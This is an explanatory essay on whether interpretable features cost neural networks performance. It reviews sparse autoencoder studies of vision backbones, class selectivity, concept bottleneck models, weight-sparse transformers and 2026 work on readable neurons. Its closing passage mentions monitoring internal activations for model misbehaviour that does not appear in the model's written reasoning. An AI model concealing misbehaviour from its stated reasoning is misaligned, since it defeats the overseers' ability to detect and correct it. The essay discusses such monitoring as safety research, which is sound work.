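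The results call for caution because sparse autoencoders can find readable directions even in a network with random weights, and autoencoders trained with different random seeds may find different directions. When Colin and colleagues trained a second autoencoder for each model, 84% of DINOv2's features had a counterpart in the new set (a cosine similarity above 0.5), but only about half of CLIP's and DINOv3's did. Restricting the analysis to these stable features changed no model's score on the pointing test by more than 3.3 points.

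### Six backbones compared

Two of the six models, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, were trained to classify labelled images. The other four, DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP, were general-purpose backbones about the size of ViT-B. To test features that matter for a prediction, Colin and colleagues trained a linear ImageNet classifier on each frozen backbone. For each of 559 photographs of different kinds of object, they picked the three features that contributed most to the classifier's prediction, which gave between 545 and 1,305 different features per model.

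*Localizability* is the score for clicking on the right spot in a new photograph. Suppose the clicked pixel is hotter than a fraction p of the pixels in the heatmap of the feature's activity, while the heatmap's average value is hotter than a fraction p_μ of them. A click on a hotter-than-average spot then scores

0.5 + 0.5 (p − p_μ) / (1 − p_μ)

A spot of average heat scores 0.5 and the hottest spot scores 1. If p_μ is 0.7, a click at the 85th percentile scores 0.75.

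The written descriptions get two *semanticity* scores. Plausibility measures how well they fit the images, and agreement measures how similar they are to other people's descriptions. The table shows the results from the 377 participants, with localizability multiplied by 100.

| Model | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (labels) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 |
| ViT-B (labels) | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 |
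| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 |

ViT-B beat all four general-purpose backbones on every measure. The differences in plausibility are larger than they look, because the scores range only from about 0.13 to 0.35, and a description of some other feature would score 0.19 on average.

But the size of the gap depends on the heatmap method. When Colin and colleagues rescored the same clicks with a different method, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and DINOv3 and CLIP both overtook ViT-S. DINOv2 and SigLIP still scored lowest.

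The test may also favour the models trained on labels. All the photographs came from ImageNet, and the researchers chose features by their contribution to ImageNet categories. Training on category labels may lead a network to build its features around things people already have words for, and a test on satellite images might give different results. ViT-B is also the only label-trained model of matching size, so the comparison has only one baseline.

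### Are better backbones harder to understand?

Colin and colleagues concluded that interpretability is unrelated to performance. They based this on the correlations between their three measures and the six models' scores on three tasks.

| Task | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classification | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
| Segmentation (ADE20K) | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.69 |
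| Telling which patches belong to the same object | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.12 |

None of these correlations is statistically significant, but with only six models, a correlation must be at least 0.81 in either direction to pass the usual test. The correlation of −0.77 has a p-value of 0.072 and a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.97 to 0.11. Even if the true correlation were −0.7, a study of six models would produce a significant result only about one time in three. The data are therefore compatible with anything from no relationship to quite a strong trade-off.

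All six correlations with classification and segmentation are negative, but they aren't independent, because the same models appear in each and the three measures of interpretability rise and fall together. The correlations largely reflect that the four general-purpose backbones classify better than the two older models and have features that people understand less well.

Among the general-purpose backbones, strong performance evidently doesn't require features as hard to locate as DINOv2's. CLIP has about the same ImageNet accuracy as DINOv2 and SigLIP, but its localizability is roughly eight points higher. DINOv3 is one of the most capable of the six models, and participants could locate its features about as well as CLIP's.

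### Compact features and broad categories

The best predictor of interpretability was *locality*, meaning how far a feature's activity concentrates in a small part of the image. Colin and colleagues measured it on each heatmap with the formula

H = (√n − ‖x‖₁ / ‖x‖₂) / (√n − 1)

where x here lists the heatmap's n pixel values, ‖x‖₁ is their sum and ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. H is 0 if the activity is the same everywhere and 1 if it is all in one pixel. If a feature is equally active in 25 of 100 pixels and silent in the rest, H is 0.56.

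Locality had a correlation of 0.91 with localizability, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. This may be because people can easily point to a feature that is active only on a bird's beak, but have to guess what the regions have in common when a feature is active over half the photograph. The scoring doesn't obviously create this result, since random clicks would score lower on a concentrated heatmap, where most pixels are below the mean. Random clicks would score 0.4 on average when the mean lies at the 70th percentile, compared with 0.5 when it lies at the median.

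The other predictor, agreement with people about broad categories, correlated at 0.84 to 0.85 with the three measures on THINGS. On the coarse triplets from Levels, the correlations were weaker (0.6 to 0.71) and not significant.

Colin and colleagues call all these figures rank correlations, but six models without ties can't produce a rank correlation of 0.91 or 0.99. The nearest possible values are 0.89, 0.94 and 1. The figures are probably ordinary correlations of the scores themselves, which a single unusual model can change a good deal. The main results include 27 correlations, and after a strict correction for that many tests, only the link between locality and plausibility remains significant.

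DINOv3 still gives some reason to take locality seriously, because its training explicitly encourages local features and it scored 8.6 points higher on localizability than DINOv2. To show that this improvement does not reduce performance, researchers would need to train the same network with and without that part of the training objective, then compare interpretability and performance. Colin and colleagues compared only finished models, which differ in other ways too.

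### An older test of nine models

In an earlier study, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested nine vision models and found that neither larger networks nor larger datasets made units easier to understand. The newest models appeared even less interpretable than older ones, which hints at a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

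Participants saw images that activate a unit strongly and images that activate it weakly, then chose which of two new images would also activate it strongly. People can pass this test without understanding the unit. For example, if the weakly activating images all show corn and one of the new images does too, the answer must be the other one.

Colin and colleagues measured how much this shortcut helps. They replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the range, which reveal little about the unit, so people should have had to guess. But people still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the transformer ViT-B/32. In the original study, they scored 83% for the ResNet-50 and 80% for the transformer. Subtracting the new baselines reverses that ranking, with a gain of more than 26 points for the transformer and 23 for the ResNet-50.

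The correction covers only two of the nine models, so it doesn't overturn the finding about scale. But it shows that a difference of a few points on this test is too small to establish which of two models is easier to understand. This weakens the claim that newer models had become worse.

### Making neurons more selective

For a linear classifier on a frozen backbone, there is a mathematical reason to doubt that readable neurons must cost anything. Let R(x) be the representation of an image x, W the classifier's weights and Q a rotation matrix. Then

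W R(x) = (W Qᵀ)(Q R(x))

If we rotate the representation R(x) to Q R(x) and adjust the classifier to match, every score stays the same. The sum of the squared weights doesn't change either, so ordinary weight decay penalizes both versions equally. But each entry of Q R(x) is a mixture of the original features. Two backbones can therefore be equally useful for this kind of transfer, even though people can understand the neurons of only one.

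This shows what is possible, not what happens when someone pushes a network toward readable neurons during training. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tried this with *class selectivity*, which researchers had commonly used to identify meaningful neurons. A neuron is selective if it responds much more to one class than to the others. The usual index is

(μ_max − μ_other) / (μ_max + μ_other)

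where μ_max is the neuron's average activation for its favourite class and μ_other is its average for the rest. If these are 0.9 and 0.1, the index is 0.8. Leavitt and Morcos added a term to the training loss that either rewarded or penalized selectivity.

Rewarding class selectivity in individual neurons significantly lowered test accuracy for every model and dataset tested. Penalizing it raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet by more than 2%. For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, cutting selectivity by a factor of 2.5 didn't affect accuracy, and cutting it almost to zero lowered accuracy by only about 2%. The networks evidently didn't need class-selective neurons, presumably because later layers can identify a class from a combination of neurons.

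This is good evidence that forcing neurons to respond to a single class lowers accuracy, but that is only one kind of readability. A neuron that detects wheels responds to cars, buses and bicycles, so it isn't very selective, yet anyone could name what it detects. Pressure to respond to a single class would discourage such shared features. That could hurt performance even more on a new task that involves wheels but none of the original vehicles, although Leavitt and Morcos's figures are for accuracy on the original task.

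### Predicting through named concepts

A *concept bottleneck model* makes its features understandable by assigning them meanings in advance. One part of the network estimates from a photograph whether each concept on a fixed list, such as "red wing" or "hooked bill", is present. A second part, often linear, predicts the species from these estimates alone. A user can see which concepts led to the prediction and correct any that are wrong. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues, who introduced the name in 2020, reported accuracy competitive with that of ordinary networks in identifying birds and grading knee X-rays.

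How much accuracy such a model loses depends on what its list of concepts leaves out. Suppose experts describe 200 equally common species, but in ten cases two species have exactly the same description. These 20 species make up 10% of the photographs, and a classifier that uses only the concepts will get at most half of them right, so its accuracy can't exceed 95%, however much data it has. An ordinary network could still distinguish the species in each pair by some difference the experts didn't list.

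Developers can recover some of the lost accuracy by training the concept predictor and the classifier together and passing on graded scores instead of yes-or-no answers. The network can then use the scores to encode differences that aren't on the concept list, for instance by scoring "red wing" 0.71 for one species and 0.74 for another with the same listed concepts. This improves predictions, but the concept's name no longer fully describes the information the classifier uses.

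Missing concepts matter more when a model is reused for other tasks. A model limited to a list of bird concepts may perform almost as well on birds as one using the full representation, yet be nearly useless for aircraft. Someone who wants a general-purpose backbone would have to anticipate which concepts future tasks will require, or keep the full representation alongside the named concepts.

### Transformers with very few connections

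Researchers can simplify a network by removing connections, without deciding in advance what its features should mean. A neuron with few connections can't easily spread a concept over many other units. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models on Python code and forced most of their weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix, and they gradually kept fewer until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models.

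To measure interpretability, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest *circuit*, or set of units and connections, that still achieved a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. They froze every unit outside the circuit at its average activation.

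At the same loss on ordinary code, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than a normal, dense model's. Deleting only the few units in a circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

The circuit that closes strings has 12 units and nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double ones, and an attention head (a part that copies information between positions in the text) copies the type of the opening mark to the end of the string. Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. Because a longer list dilutes this average, the explanation predicts that the model will fail on long nested lists. Gao and colleagues confirmed this failure in the complete model and in dense models of similar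 ability.

Sparse models are easier to understand, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model wider, with the same number of nonzero weights, improved both, so using more computation can ease the trade-off between readability and performance. Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect this kind of training to produce a frontier model.

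Small circuits aren't always easy to understand. The researchers picked three that looked simple, and explaining each in detail took about a day. The main components of the string circuit have only 41 connections to the whole network. Those of the bracket circuit have 283, and components that the short explanation leaves out add another 1,217. Some units also do things outside the task.

A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), tested single weights and found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones have an understandable role, unlike the weights of dense models. The paper also claims that people can explain a large fraction of all the weights, but it counts zeros as trivially explained, and the great majority of weights in a very sparse model are zero.

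Developers might be able to keep a dense model for the actual work and use a sparse one to understand it. In preliminary experiments, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with linear maps that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. The dense model keeps its performance, but training the readable sparse model takes extra computation.

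### The case that ordinary neurons are already readable

Both sparse autoencoders and weight-sparse training start from the assumption that ordinary neurons are too tangled to study directly. Several groups disputed this in 2026. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons in the hidden layers of language models form as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders produce, and they used these neurons to trace circuits.

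In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire made a much broader claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata had helped popularize the idea of superposition, partly through a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks the neuron detects a V shape. He also thinks most neurons that seem to mix unrelated things started with one idea and expanded from it. He describes a neuron in a language model that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself".

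Cammarata's preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B considered each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90% of these halves had one main function, 7% had two related functions, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model, GPT-2 XL. Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* (2026) points out that the two figures aren't directly comparable. The Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) reports a better comparison, in which Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL and judged that about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons have one main meaning. The sampling error on that figure is about four percentage points either way. Since the model hadn't changed, the increase must come from better tools, a more generous standard, or both.

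Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks this is partly because Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely. He also objected that several of the examples still look mixed, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026). A broad enough description can fit almost any set of examples.

A description that predicts new activations is harder to dismiss. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents experiment on neurons in another Qwen model and write descriptions of them. Given only a description, a second model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. This is fairly easy for a neuron about, say, Colorado, because random passages seldom mention anything similar. In a more demanding test, the researchers switched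 off a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that this method could repair.

Weak activations are less well understood but also matter less. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's loss by 2.9%. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles. The pseudonymous writer testingthewaters argued in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026) that the choice of text could also affect the results. Descriptions that work on ordinary documents might fail on gibberish or on prompts designed to make a model misbehave, where understanding the model would be most valuable.

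*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, instead looks at what a neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron fires for both a password-cracking tool and the author of a Gospel. The inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds the name "John" (the tool is John the Ripper). In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Facts were still spread over many neurons, though most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

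### What this changes about the cost

If these findings hold up, developers have less reason to accept a large loss of performance to get units with recognizable meanings. Cammarata's results on InceptionV1 suggest that the same changes can help a network learn and make it easier to understand. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. With later architectural improvements, intended to help deep layers learn, he judges that 99 to 100% of them are, at the same model size and with the same training data. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly interpretable, though smaller networks used coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car.

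For vision backbones, the evidence is limited. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and his figures for InceptionV1 are judgments about how interpretable neurons are. Such judgments need testing, because people's confidence was a poor predictor of their understanding in the study by Colin and colleagues. The studies of language models also examined neurons inside the hidden layers, whereas a downstream classifier on a vision transformer receives the final output vector. That vector combines contributions from many such neurons, so its entries may be hard to interpret even if each neuron is clear.

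Recognizing what individual units represent also doesn't completely explain a model. The Hindustan Times reported Nanda's worry that a neuron with a harmless meaning could contribute to something harmful when it fires together with others. Weight-sparse models explain more because their small circuits show how the units work together, which might justify the extra computation for some uses.

Other uses need much less than a complete explanation. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at decomposing whole networks, but now concentrates on nearer-term safety work such as monitoring a model's internal activations for misbehaviour that doesn't show in its written reasoning. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested how well ordinary neurons serve such purposes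 without additional training. Neurons chosen for their apparent meaning generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons worked about as well as trained methods for steering a model's behaviour.
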